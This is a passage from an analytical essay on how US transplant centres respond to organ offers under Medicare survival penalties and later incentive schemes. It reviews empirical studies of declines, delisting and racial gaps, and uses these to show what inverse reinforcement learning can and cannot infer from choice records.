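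Stith and Hirth tried to separate the effect of Medicare's penalty from the effect of publishing survival results. The registry had published these results online since 2001, but Medicare did not begin enforcing a standard based on them until June 2007. Using data on 266 kidney centres from 2001 to 2012, Stith and Hirth found no significant response to a bad report before enforcement began. After that, centres that broke the standard did fewer transplants from both deceased and living donors, and centres that almost broke it made smaller reductions. They found no significant improvement in survival after transplantation.

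Their explanation is that kidney patients have little power to punish a poor centre by leaving, since there are far more patients than kidneys. A regulator can punish it, and doing fewer operations may cost the centre less than improving them. The timing supports this account, although other things also changed around mid-2007. A federal campaign to increase donation had ended only months earlier, and a new electronic system for sending offers was just coming into use. Those changes affected every centre, so they do less to explain why the badly rated ones behaved differently.

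Ouayogodé (2019) found a less bleak result in data from 2003 to 2010. Relative to average centres, 12% of transplants moved away from low-performing ones, but organ failures at the low performers also fell by two percentage points per six-month period. Ouayogodé acknowledges that this fall might reflect better care or more cautious selection. It could also reflect chance, because some centres get flagged during an unlucky stretch and their results would probably improve afterwards whatever they did.

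A fall in transplant volume at a flagged centre is not necessarily bad for patients. Heaphy, Goldfarb and colleagues (2013), in *Prognostic Value of SRTR Kidney Transplant Report Cards in the United States*, found that, after adjustment, patients who had transplants at previously flagged centres died in the first year at a rate 40% higher than others. If a flag is that informative, patients would have been wise to have some of the lost operations elsewhere. The volume studies are good evidence that ratings have consequences, but poor evidence about how surgeons respond to organ offers.

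### Who joins the list and who leaves it

A centre can also lower its risk before any organ is available, by choosing which patients to list. Ouayogodé found that registrations at low-performing centres fell by 15% after the regulation. In an informal survey at a 2009 national meeting, which Ouayogodé and Schnier cite, staff from low-performing centres were more likely than others to report tightening their selection of patients and donors.

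Ouayogodé and Schnier then tested the effect on registrations with a choice model closely related to the softmax rule. They used the registrations of 245,090 kidney candidates at 228 centres to estimate how each centre's appeal depended on its distance, waiting list and latest report. In the simpler of their two models, a failing report deterred patients more once the regulation was in force. But they mainly concluded that registrations responded to bad reports about equally with or without the regulation.

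This finding need not contradict Stith and Hirth's, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Stith and Hirth measured transplants and removals from the list, which the centre largely controls. Ouayogodé and Schnier studied registrations, each of which needs a patient who wants the centre, a doctor who refers the patient and a centre that agrees. They modelled all of this as the patient's choice, "for simplicity". If centres became choosier while patients stayed indifferent to the regulation, the result would appear in the model as a change in what patients wanted. Inferring a reward from a choice therefore requires deciding whose choice it was.

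Removals from the waiting list are easier to interpret. Stith and Hirth found that centres in breach of the standard removed more patients as too sick for a transplant, or because they had transferred elsewhere. *The Impact of CMS Policy on Delisting of "Too Sick" Liver Transplant Candidates* (Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues, 2016) covers 90,765 adults at 102 centres from 2002 to 2012. Removals for severe illness rose by 16% when the rule took effect and kept rising afterwards, by about 3% a quarter according to the summary, though the table gives a change in trend of only 1%. Deaths in the year after a transplant did not change.

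The liver study had no comparison group. It compared the national trend before June 2007 with the trend after, so anything else that happened to liver patients that summer would look like an effect of the rule. But the jump is large, and the patients' recorded characteristics were similar before and after, which makes a sudden wave of sicker candidates unlikely. Dolgin did not blame the centres, telling KERA News (2016) that once there is a "benchmark, you try to meet that".

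These decisions affect studies of organ offers because they determine which patients can receive offers. If a centre worried about its measured performance removes its sickest patients from the waiting list, its remaining offers will be for healthier patients, and its acceptance rate could even rise.

### Answers to individual offers

Ng's working paper provides the most direct evidence on the decision to accept or decline an offer. It uses about 282,000 kidney offers from 2003 to 2012, excluding 2007, all made to the two highest-ranked patients for each donor. Centres further down the list might treat earlier refusals as a warning about the kidney, and limiting the sample to the top two patients mostly avoids this problem.

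Surgeons told Ng that centres kept track of their own numbers between official reports. Ng therefore rebuilt each centre's observed-to-expected death ratio for the day of each offer, using the registry's published model. The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in acceptance among centres with a given ratio, from before the rule to after it, and subtracts the change among centres with a ratio below 0.5, which presumably had little to fear:

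effect = (near, after − near, before) − (far, after − far, before)

If acceptance fell from 30% to 25% at centres near the threshold and rose from 30% to 31% at centres far from it, the estimated effect would be −6 percentage points.

Ng estimated that acceptance fell by 6.1 percentage points, or 22% of the average rate, at centres just below the 1.5 threshold. The estimate adjusts for patient and kidney characteristics and for lasting differences between centres. Small centres reacted more than large ones, as expected, since a single bad outcome changes a small centre's ratio more. At ratios between 1.2 and 1.3, for example, acceptance fell by 9.3 points at small centres and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points at large ones.

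The type of kidney and patient mattered too, mainly at centres that were not yet in danger. At ratios between 0.9 and 1.0, acceptance of high-risk kidneys for high-risk patients fell by 5.8 points, while the change for low-risk pairs was indistinguishable from zero. Centres close to the threshold turned down more offers of every kind. "You can always find a reason to turn organs down," Lloyd Ratner of Columbia told the *New York Times* in 2012, describing the temptation after a few bad outcomes (quoted in Ng).

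This pattern makes reward inference harder. An analyst who knew the donor and the patient but not the centre's running ratio would find that high-risk pairs had become less attractive after 2007, and would probably attribute the change to clinical caution. The analyst would need to include the ratio in the model to see that part of this caution rose and fell with the centre's recent deaths.

The size of Ng's effect is best treated as approximate. Ng reconstructed the ratio, and centres may have kept worse records of it or none. The ratio counts patients who are still alive as successes before the year is up. It also leaves out the requirement of more than three excess deaths, which protects the small centres that seem to react most. The estimates are also unstable near the threshold. The effect is −3.3 points just before the last step to the threshold, −6.1 at that step, and a statistically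 insignificant −1.9 just past it.

Centres in the comparison group may have worried about the threshold more than the method assumes. Centres began a six-month period with a ratio below 0.5 on 1,137 occasions. They ended the period at 1.5 or above on 33 of those occasions, but between 1.0 and 1.5 on only 7. These jumps probably come from small programmes, where a single death can push the ratio past the threshold. Those centres had reason to worry, so the true effect of the rule could be larger than Ng's comparison suggests.

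An older report is less supportive. *Analysis of Changes to Transplantation Practices in the Period Surrounding the Initiation* (2011), which CMS commissioned from the University of Michigan Kidney Epidemiology and Cost Center, covered 221 kidney programmes around the time the new rule began. The predicted risk of the transplants performed rose by about 13% between 2001 and 2010, with increases in both flagged and unflagged programmes. The 31 programmes flagged both early and late in the period did not start to accept fewer "good" kidneys. They did use a shrinking share of expanded criteria kidneys, but that decline had begun in 2004, three years before the rule. The 17 programmes flagged only early in the period tended to increase their share between 2006 and 2010.

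Two differences in method help reconcile the findings. The Michigan team defined good kidneys as ones that most programmes would accept for a wide range of patients, and excluded expanded criteria kidneys. That leaves out the doubtful organs, where a centre's rating and a patient's interest are most likely to conflict. The report also averaged over long periods, while Ng looked at where a centre stood on the day of an offer. If a centre became cautious for three months after a run of deaths, a yearly average would barely change. Still, Ng found some extra refusals of low-risk kidneys near the threshold, which the Michigan report does not show.

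Ng found little change in deaths. Among patients who had received a first offer, being at a centre near the threshold had an estimated effect of −0.5 percentage points on the chance of dying within a year, with a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. The share of kidneys that went unused was also fairly stable. Ng interprets this to mean that kidneys refused by centres worried about the threshold were accepted further down the list by less worried centres, so the rule mostly changed who received them. However, one year is a short time to judge this, because dialysis can keep a patient alive much longer. In a population this large, an effect within the margin of error could also mean many additional deaths.

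### Does risk adjustment already protect centres?

The registry's model already adjusts for risky kidneys, both for the expanded criteria label and for each donor characteristic that defines it, yet centres often defend their caution by arguing that such kidneys hurt their ratings. The University of Michigan report warned that some programmes might be overlooking this adjustment. A programme that stopped using older donors' kidneys would have fewer failures but would also be expected to have fewer, so its ratio of actual to expected failures might not improve and could get worse.

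Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues (2016) tested the complaint that using high-risk kidneys harms a programme's ratings in *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality Reports*. Kidneys in the riskiest 15% on a standard donor index failed more often, but programmes that used more of them were no more likely to get a poor evaluation once the registry had adjusted for risk. When the team removed these transplants from the June 2015 evaluations, the same programmes were still rated as underperforming, because they also did worse than expected with ordinary kidneys. Ratings did not suffer either in a simulation in which programmes transplanted more kidneys like those currently discarded.

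This is strong evidence against the common version of the complaint. If it is right, many refusals are meant to protect centres from a penalty they were never likely to receive, and explaining the risk adjustment clearly might do more good than repealing the penalty. The centres' behaviour would then come from an incentive combined with a mistaken belief about that incentive.

Two doubts remain. First, the programmes that used high-risk kidneys had chosen to, and they may have been better at it than the programmes that refused them, so a hesitant centre can't be sure that it would do as well. Second, as in the worked example, a fair adjustment protects a centre only on average, and a small centre one failure from the threshold could reach it by chance before its results average out. Ng also suggests that the outcomes of risky transplants vary more in ways the model can't explain.

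So the fear seems exaggerated for most centres most of the time, but reasonable for a few. Ng's results only partly fit that description. Small centres near the threshold reacted strongly, which looks like a sensible response to a real danger. Centres with ordinary ratios also refused high-risk pairs, which is harder to justify and looks like a mistake in light of Snyder and colleagues' findings.

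### What replaced the rule

CMS raised the ratio threshold from 1.5 to 1.85 in 2016. In 2019 it dropped the survival test for centres renewing their approval, partly out of concern that the test had led programmes to avoid some patients and organs. New programmes still had to pass it. The repeal removed the most severe penalty, but the registry still published survival results, the network still reviewed poor performers, and insurers could still read the reports. Rule changes like this one can help separate incentives from values, but only if the analyst accounts for the pressures that remained.

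Schold, in *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation*, had suggested pairing survival measures with others that reward growth. The network moved in that direction in 2023, when it began to review programmes that decline too much. Its offer acceptance ratio is

(accepted offers + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2)

Adding 2 to both the actual and expected acceptances pulls the ratio towards 1 when there are few offers, so a few refusals don't give a small programme a very low score. The network reviews an adult programme when its ratio is more likely than not to be below 0.30. A centre with 100 expected acceptances and 28 actual ones scores 30/102, or 0.29, and would qualify for review. This standard is lenient, since a centre can avoid review while accepting less than a third as many offers as the model predicts.

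The registry calculates expected acceptances by fitting a model to how often centres across the country already accept similar organs for similar patients. Suppose fear of bad ratings had once halved acceptance of some class of kidneys everywhere, from 4% to 2%. The model would then predict 2%, and a centre that accepted 2% would score 1. The measure can identify a centre that is more cautious than its peers, but neither it nor a reward inferred from the same record could detect caution that all centres share.

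Medicare's current kidney trial, the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model, pays for volume directly. It began in July 2025 and is due to run for six years. Under the terms that CMS set in December 2024, a hospital can earn up to 60 points for the number of transplants it performs relative to a target, 20 for its offer acceptance ratio and 20 for the survival of its transplanted kidneys. Above 60 points, the payment for each Medicare transplant is

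$15,000 × (score − 60) / 40

so a score of 80 brings $7,500. Scores from 41 to 59 bring neither a payment nor a charge. At 40 or below the hospital owes money, though CMS waived these charges in the first year. The maximum payment and charge are unchanged in the second year, which began in July 2026.

This reverses the balance of the 2007 rule. A hospital now loses points for refusing a usable kidney, and loses relatively few for a failed transplant. CMS chose the participating hospitals by randomly selecting regions, which should eventually allow a cleaner comparison than was possible in any study of the 2007 rule. It is early for survival results, because the one-year outcome of a kidney transplanted in June 2026, the last month of the first year, will not be known until June 2027. In the meantime, a rise in acceptance at these hospitals would be ambiguous in a new way, because surgeons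 might be giving up excessive caution or accepting kidneys they would rather refuse.

The reporting calendar may also affect decisions about heart offers. An analysis published in 2026 found that acceptance of heart offers rose in May, just after an April reporting deadline. A centre worried about its current report might put off a risky transplant until the next period, when it would have more time to balance a failure with successes. The analysts were right to be cautious about that explanation, because donor supply and staffing also change with the seasons. A more convincing test would check whether the rise is larger at centres close to being penalised.

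Organ procurement organisations (OPOs) respond to oversight too. In Anagnostides and colleagues' figures, out-of-sequence allocation more than halved between 2024 and early 2026, as federal officials began to scrutinise it. There was no comparison group free of that scrutiny, so the fall may have had other causes, but it was fast and followed years of growth. Out-of-sequence allocation also affects the record of centres' decisions, because when an OPO skips a patient, that patient's centre has no offer to accept or decline. As OPOs return to following the ranking, centres will receive more offers of hard-to-place organs, and their acceptance rates may drop even if surgeons have become no more cautious.

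## Clinical and practical reasons for declining an organ

Fear of a penalty can explain only a minority of refusals. In Ng's data, centres declined roughly 72% of the kidneys offered to the two highest-ranked patients, and the 2007 rule added about six percentage points at centres near the threshold. Surgeons have other reasons for declining, and each should produce its own pattern in the record.

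| Reason for declining | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| The organ is bad for this patient | More refusals as the risks of donor and patient rise, and poor results when similar patients receive such organs |
| A better organ is likely soon | More refusals where good organs are plentiful, and for patients who can safely wait |
| The centre prefers another of its patients | The same centre accepts the organ for somebody lower on the list |
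| Staff, beds or transport are lacking | Refusals that cluster at busy times and on distant organs, whatever the patient's risk |
| Earlier refusals look like a warning | Equally good organs fare differently once one of them has collected more refusals |

In Ng's data, refusals rise after a run of deaths. This does not quite prove that teams were protecting their ratings, because a careful team may avoid difficult cases until it understands what went wrong. But teams presumably did that before 2007 too, so such caution does not easily explain a change that began with the rule.

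### When the organ suits somebody else

Some organs are unusable, but the kidneys that Husain and colleagues studied were all eventually transplanted. Centres had declined 84% of them for at least one patient, and 27% went outside the local area after centres had declined them for every local candidate. Centres even declined 84.5% of the offers in which donor and patient had no mismatch on the main tissue types.

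These kidneys were good enough for someone, but not necessarily right for everyone. For example, a kidney from a 65-year-old may be a poor choice for a 30-year-old patient but a good one for a 70-year-old.

*Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 centres that had no local competitors between 2015 and 2019. These centres could decline a local kidney for their highest-ranked patient and still accept it for another of their patients. Of the 4,668 kidneys they transplanted, only 32% went to the highest-ranked patient. The rest typically went to the patient ranked fourth. Kidneys also often went to lower-ranked patients nationally. Across all 231 centres that transplanted local kidneys in 2019, 76% of those kidneys went to a lower-ranked patient at the same centre.

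In these cases the kidney was usable and the hospital had the staff to transplant it, so the centre must usually have declined it because it didn't suit the patient. King and colleagues compared patients on a score of expected survival after a transplant, which runs from 0 (longest) to 100. When a centre refused a kidney because of the donor's age or the organ's quality, the patient it passed over typically scored 10 points better than the eventual recipient. This makes clinical sense, because a patient with many years ahead needs a kidney that will last and can often wait for one. It also helps explain why only 24% of the lowest-quality kidneys went to the top-ranked patient.

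Matching explains fewer of the refusals of the best kidneys, which would suit nearly anyone. Only 44% of the kidneys in the best fifth of the quality scale went to the top-ranked patient. Some of the patients passed over were presumably ill that day or had antibodies against the donor. But for 40% of these refusals, centres gave the donor's age or the organ's quality as the reason, and then transplanted the kidneys into other patients of their own.

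A centre might also be trying to put each kidney where it will add the most years of life. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2020), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, estimate that kidney allocation adds 9.29 years per transplant on average, 1.75 more than random assignment would. The highest possible average is 14.08 years, but most of that gain would come from choosing relatively healthy patients, who would live longer even without a transplant. A surgeon who passes over a sicker patient may therefore be trying to increase total survival, contrary to the list's priorities. IRL could detect this preference but could not determine whether the centre was entitled to act on it.

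### What waiting is worth

A decision-maker may also decline an organ in the hope of getting a better one. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs*, model kidney decisions in the New York City area as an optimal stopping problem, which is the problem of when to stop searching and accept what is on offer. At each offer, the decision-maker compares the value of this transplant with the value of staying on the list. The value of staying depends on which kidneys will arrive, how likely the patient is to die or become too sick first, and how many of those kidneys patients higher on the list will take.

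A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a good kidney is worth 10 to the patient and an ordinary one 6, measured against never having a transplant. Good kidneys reach this patient at a rate of g per year, the patient dies or leaves the list at a rate of δ per year, and ρ is the yearly discount on future benefits. If none of these rates changes, the value of holding out for a good kidney is

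V = 10 × g / (g + δ + ρ)

The fraction is the chance that the good kidney arrives before the patient leaves the list, reduced a little because the benefit comes later. With ρ at 0.05, an offer of an ordinary kidney gives these results:

| Good kidneys per year (g) | Rate of death or removal (δ) | Value of holding out | Best answer to an ordinary kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 7.7 | Decline |
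| 0.15 | 0.10 | 5.0 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.0 | Accept |

Only the patient's prospects differ between the rows, so misjudging them can lead to the wrong decision. A surgeon who believes that g is 0.5 when it is 0.15 will decline, leaving the patient 1 unit worse off.

The model is also one way to explain King and colleagues' results. A patient at the top of the list will probably be near the top for the next kidney too, so g is high and the patient loses little by refusing. Someone further down has more reason to accept the current offer.

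It is harder to establish whether patients benefit from waiting for a better kidney. In King and colleagues' study, 3,015 people joined one of the 11 lists and received a deceased donor's kidney within the five years. The centres had passed over 48% of them at least once, and those patients waited a median of 10.4 months, against 3.7 for the others. The kidneys they finally received had a median score of 47 on the standard donor index, where lower is better. That was modestly better than their first local offers, which had a median of 59, but worse than the best offers they had while waiting, which had a median of 28.

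The comparison with the best offer is unfair to the surgeons, because the best of several offers will usually be better than the one they accepted, and nobody knew at the time that it was the best. The comparison with the first offer is biased in their favor, because it leaves out everyone who died waiting.

*Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues, 2025) included those deaths. It used national records of heart, liver and lung offers from 2010 to 2020 to compare patients whose centres declined an organ with the patients immediately below them on the list who received it. The death rate among patients whose centres declined was 16% higher for hearts, 74% higher for livers and 21% higher for lungs. Much of the danger came from waiting. Among patients who later received another organ, liver and lung recipients survived no better than the people who had taken the declined organ,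 while heart recipients survived somewhat better.

These patients were next to each other on the waiting list and similar in urgency, so comparing them is fairer than comparing whole centres. But the comparison can't account for what the surgeon saw at the time of the offer. If a centre declined an organ because its patient had developed an infection, the infection could explain both the refusal and the patient's death.

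### Refusals read as warnings

When an organ is offered to the thirtieth patient on a list, the surgeon knows that it was declined for the first 29. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied how this affects decisions, using 9,384 answers to offers of blood type A kidneys from one Texas organ procurement organization, of which only 2.9% were acceptances.

In Zhang's model each kidney has some quality θ that the record doesn't capture. Across all kidneys it has mean μ and variance σθ². Each decision-maker receives a private signal s, such as a doctor's opinion, which equals θ plus noise with variance σs². Someone with only that signal would estimate the quality as

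E(θ | s) = (σθ² s + σs² μ) / (σθ² + σs²)

so a noisier signal gets less weight. A person further down the list also knows that the signals above fell short of whatever those patients required, and so lowers the estimate. The resulting refusal then lowers the next person's estimate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a class of kidneys are bad, and that surgeons decline 95% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. After one refusal, the chance that a kidney is bad is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. After ten independent refusals, it is 85%. But if the last nine surgeons just followed the first, it is still 54%. The next surgeon can't easily tell whether the refusals were independent, especially since several in a row may come from one hospital answering for several patients.

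Zhang's most striking evidence, from 58 donors who each supplied two kidneys, is weaker than it looks. The two kidneys from each donor had the same recorded characteristics, but on average one went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Zhang grouped the kidneys by which of the pair was accepted sooner, so chance alone would create a gap. If every patient in an endless queue had an independent 2.9% chance of accepting, the averages would be about 17 and 51.

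The statistical model is more convincing. Zhang found that each earlier refusal reduced the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, after adjusting for the recorded features of kidney and patient and for the kidney's hours on ice. Over 30 refusals, this cuts the odds by about a third. Zhang also tested a version of the model with unrecorded defects that every surgeon could see, which would produce a similar pattern, and it fitted the data less well. In simulations, patients used kidneys much more efficiently when they learned the reasons for earlier refusals.

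An earlier refusal often seems to be a poor warning about an organ's quality. Choi, Mulvihill and colleagues (2020), in *Transplant Center Variability in Organ Offer Acceptance and Mortality Among US Patients*, found that five-year survival did not differ significantly between recipients of hearts accepted for the first-ranked patient and recipients of hearts that centres had previously declined. Husain and colleagues cite a similar result for kidneys. These comparisons include only organs that somebody eventually judged worth using, perhaps after careful examination or because the centre had special experience. They suggest that a surgeon should investigate a refused organ rather than assume it is unsuitable.

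Inverse reinforcement learning has difficulty distinguishing a surgeon who declines an organ because others did from one who has high standards. If the analyst leaves out the number of earlier refusals, the model will attribute their effect to factors that tend to accompany them, such as an older donor or a longer time in cold storage.

### Centres that see the same organs

The reasons so far concern particular patients and organs. Centres also differ from one another, even when their patients and offers look alike. For livers, hearts and lungs, researchers have measured how often centres accept an organ offered to the first-ranked patient:

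| Organ | Accepted for the first-ranked patient | Lowest centre | Highest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 37.4% | 15.7% | 58.1% |
| Heart | 32.0% | 12.3% | 61.5% |
| Lung | 29.9% | 9% | 67% |

The liver figures come from Goldberg and colleagues' (2016) study of 23,740 livers. Its results appear in a review by Sharif (2022), *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*. The heart figures come from Choi and colleagues' study of 19,703 hearts at 93 centres between 2007 and 2017. Both teams adjusted the centres' rates for organ quality and how ill the patients were. The lung figures come from a meeting abstract by Choi, Mulvihill and colleagues (2019), *Center Variability in Organ Offer Acceptance and Waitlist Mortality in Lung Transplantation*.

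King, Husain and colleagues found in *Major Variation across Local Transplant Centers in Probability of Kidney Transplant* that a listed patient's chance of a kidney transplant differed up to tenfold even between centres with the same local supply. Husain described a 16-fold gap across the country.

Local supply matters, as the value of waiting would predict, but it doesn't explain most of this variation. *Center-Level Probability of Kidney Transplant Varies Considerably for Waitlisted Patients* found that, in its more recent group of patients, the chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within three years ranged from 7.8% to 17.1% across the country's transplant regions, and varied more between centres within a region. Stewart, Robinson and colleagues, in *Center Variation is the Major Driver*, also found that centres account for more of the inequality in access than geography does.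 Goldberg told Penn Medicine that liver centres within a few miles of each other varied dramatically, even with the best organs.

Differences in skill and resources could account for some of the rest. A team that rarely transplants older kidneys may be right to avoid them. Sharif points out that many offers arrive outside working hours, when information about the donor is limited and staff are under stress, and that hospitals differ in how many surgeons, operating theatres and intensive care beds they have. Surgeons also disagree about risk. Sharif cites a survey, unrelated to transplants, that asked 767 surgeons about the same hypothetical patients. Differences in how the surgeons saw the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their willingness to operate.

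If skill and logistics matter, centres should differ most over difficult organs, and they do. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* compares 193 centres between 2021 and 2023 using the median odds ratio. This is how many times higher the odds of acceptance typically are at the more willing of two randomly chosen centres. The ratio was 2.52 for kidneys in the worst 15% on the donor index, 3.58 for such kidneys that had also spent more than 24 hours on ice, and 4.86 for kidneys of any quality that had spent more than 36 hours on ice. But a centre that fears for its rating would also be wary of difficult organs, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

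Comparisons with other countries show that decline rates can vary widely without the American rules. *Excellence in Organ Utilisation*, a British report, gives decline rates for donor hearts that range from 53% to 88% across the United Kingdom's centres. These centres also have their survival results compared, but not under the American rules. Those rules may still affect how cautious centres are overall. Sharif cites an estimate that 62% of the kidneys discarded in the United States would have been transplantable if American centres had accepted kidneys as French ones did. France discarded 9.1% of its kidneys, compared with 17.9% in the United States.

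Clinical and practical reasons therefore explain a good deal about which organs are declined and for which patients, but much less about why one centre accepts offers several times as often as its neighbour. Ratings may explain some of the remaining difference, as may training, habit and mistaken beliefs, but acceptance rates alone can't show how much each contributes.

### Racial gaps

Refusals also differ by the patient's race. Between 2018 and 2023, centres accepted the first heart offered to 17.5% of White women, 14.0% of Black women, 10.3% of White men and 7.9% of Black men, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Donor Heart Acceptance by Race and Gender on Transplant Waitlist* (2024).

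The difference in offer acceptance between Black and White heart candidates seems to come mainly from where they are listed. Breathett, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Center and Geographic Variability in Acceptance of the First Donor Heart*, studied the first offers to 20,668 candidates. After adjustment for the patient, the donor and the offer, the odds of acceptance were 16% lower for Black candidates than for White candidates. Adjusting for the listing centre as well reduced the gap to 2%, which was not statistically significant. Centres with a smaller share of Black candidates accepted more hearts overall.

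For livers and lungs, Adam and colleagues still found lower odds of acceptance for Black candidates when they compared patients within the same centres, by about 7% for livers and 20% for lungs. Before they adjusted for details of the patient's health and circumstances, the gaps were 17% and 29%. Part of the difference therefore reflects things that the priority score misses. The liver score, for example, counts creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, only up to a ceiling. In the study, 13% of Black liver patients were above the ceiling, compared with 6% of White patients. A surgeon might have a sound clinical reason to decline more livers for such patients, but the patients get no extra priority to make up for it.

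The remaining gap could reflect bias, or medical and social facts missing from the registry. Adam and colleagues also found that the odds of acceptance were 10% to 13% higher when donor and patient were of the same race, although the medical evidence for preferring such matches is mixed.

An analyst who fitted a reward to the heart offers without including the centre would give a negative weight to being Black, even if no surgeon treated patients at the same centre differently because of race. Someone might read that weight as prejudice, and a machine that pursued the reward would apply it to patients at every centre. Including the centre removes the weight but does not help the Black patients listed at more cautious centres.

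### Deaths after a refusal

Patients at centres that accept fewer organs are more likely to die on the waiting list. Choi and colleagues found that the risk of death on the heart waiting list was 27% lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in a centre's acceptance rate. In Goldberg and colleagues' liver data, each five-percentage-point decrease in acceptance was associated with 27% higher odds of death.

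The refusals probably caused some of these deaths, but cautious centres may also differ in other ways, such as how well they care for people who are waiting, or how ill their patients are with problems the registry doesn't record. Husain and colleagues found that patients in states with higher odds of death on the list had also received more offers before they died, but noted that people who wait longer receive more offers. The patients who died were also older than those who received a deceased donor's kidney, and 59% of them had diabetes, compared with 36% of recipients. Older age and diabetes make waiting dangerous, which is a reason to accept sooner, but they also make surgery riskier.

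The association doesn't appear in every study. *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs*, which covers 2014 to 2019, reports no correlation between a programme's waiting-list deaths and its use of riskier livers. Use of riskier livers is a narrower measure than overall acceptance, so this doesn't directly contradict Goldberg's result. According to *Evaluation of Case Volumes of a Heart Transplant Program and Short-term Outcomes*, one heart programme raised its acceptance rate from 6.4% to 20.5% and went from about 12 transplants a year to 58, while deaths on its waiting list stayed at about three a year. This is weak evidence either way, because there were so few deaths and a new national allocation policy started at the same time.

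Even if greater caution does cause more deaths, that would not show which refusals were mistakes. In the first row of the waiting example, declining the ordinary kidney is the right decision, but the patient has a one in six chance (0.10/(0.10 + 0.5)) of dying or leaving the list before a good kidney arrives. A reviewer who saw only the files of patients with that outcome would find a usable kidney, a refusal and often a death, and would find the same in the file of a patient whose surgeon had been wrong to wait.

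## What can and cannot be recovered from choices alone

A reviewer who had every file, including those of patients who waited and did well, could work out exactly how often the centre accepts each kind of kidney for each kind of patient. Reward inference starts from those frequencies, so once the reviewer knows them exactly, more data of the same kind cannot resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

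### Only the difference counts

The softmax rule makes the probability of each answer proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the answer's immediate reward plus the value of what is likely to follow. The odds of acceptance are therefore

P / (1 − P) = exp(Q_accept − Q_decline)

Taking logarithms gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Q_accept − Q_decline = R

The left side is the log-odds of acceptance, which an analyst can compute from the record. The right side contains only the difference between the value of accepting and the value of declining. A centre that accepts 27% of some class of kidneys has an R of −1, whether it values accepting at 5 and declining at 6, or accepting at −20 and declining at −19.

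The unit of reward is also arbitrary. If everything mattered twice as much to a centre and its choices were also twice as random, the probability of each choice would stay the same. Analysts usually fix the randomness at 1. This makes it hard to compare rewards between centres, since a larger weight may mean a stronger preference or a more consistent team.

### What "accept" absorbs when "decline" is zero

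To report a reward for each answer, an analyst has to choose a reference point, usually by setting the reward of declining to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* correctly calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of preferences. However, the resulting numbers are easy to misread.

Suppose a centre thinks a transplant with today's kidney is worth 5 to the patient, and staying on the list for a later kidney is worth 4. Declining also keeps a possible failure off the centre's record, which is worth 2 to the centre. Accepting is then worth 5 and declining 6, so R is −1. If the analyst treats each offer as a separate decision and sets the reward of declining to zero, the reward of accepting comes out at −1. The centre thinks the patient would do better with the transplant, but a reader might take the −1 to mean that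 the centre thinks it would harm the patient.

The reward values depend on the normalisation used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the method from a single reference action to a family of normalisations. One of these makes the rewards in each situation sum to zero, which here would give −0.5 for accepting and +0.5 for declining.

A model that looks ahead can do better, because it calculates the value of waiting separately from the reward of accepting. If it correctly values waiting at 4, the reward it infers for accepting rises to 3. That is still 2 less than the transplant is worth to the patient, because the model has no separate term for the safety of the centre's record and so subtracts it from the reward of accepting.

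An analyst sometimes has good reason to fix one action's reward in advance. In a well-known economic model of bus maintenance, the reference action is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst can look up. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that an "outside option" may reasonably get an immediate reward of zero. Under the 2007 rule, however, declining an organ also protected the centre, so although it looks like an outside option, zero was probably the wrong reward for exactly the centres that regulators worried about.

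### One record, two forecasts

Suppose that a centre's answers follow

log-odds of acceptance = benefit − weight × excess risk

where excess risk is how much likelier the kidney is to fail within a year than a typical one. The benefit is 1 and the weight is 10. For a kidney with an excess risk of 0.2, the log-odds are 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so the centre accepts 27% of such kidneys.

The weight could come entirely from fear of what a failure would do to the centre's rating (the penalty account) or entirely from concern for the person who would receive the kidney (the patient account). If the regulator abolished the penalty and nothing else changed, the weight would disappear under the penalty account, raising the log-odds to 1 and acceptance to 73%. Under the patient account, acceptance would stay at 27%.

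| Excess risk | Acceptance now, on either account | After abolition, penalty account | After abolition, patient account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 73% | 12% |

The second column is all that the analyst sees. A wide range of kidneys helps in one way, because it lets the analyst estimate the benefit and the weight separately. But the weight is a sum,

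weight = concern for the patient + fear of the penalty

and only the sum affects the centre's answers. Ten million offers would pin it down to 10.00 and still leave the split unknown.

Mixtures of concern for the patient and fear of the penalty fit the record equally well. If fear of the penalty makes up half the weight, abolishing the penalty would raise acceptance of the 0.2 kidneys to 50%. The record is also consistent with forecasts outside the range of 27% to 73%. A team that enjoys difficult cases might have a weight of −5 on the patient's side and 15 on the penalty's side. It would make the same decisions today, but would accept 88% of these kidneys after abolition. An analyst can sensibly rule this out using knowledge of surgeons, but that knowledge doesn't come from the record of offers.

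We can separate the two parts of the weight only if one changes while the other stays fixed. Ng used such variation by comparing centres at different distances from the Medicare threshold, and comparing different rules is a more general way to get it.

### How many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. They worked out which rewards do so when the expert always acts optimally and the reward depends only on the situation. A reward that is zero everywhere is always one of them, but it is useless because it makes every way of behaving optimal.

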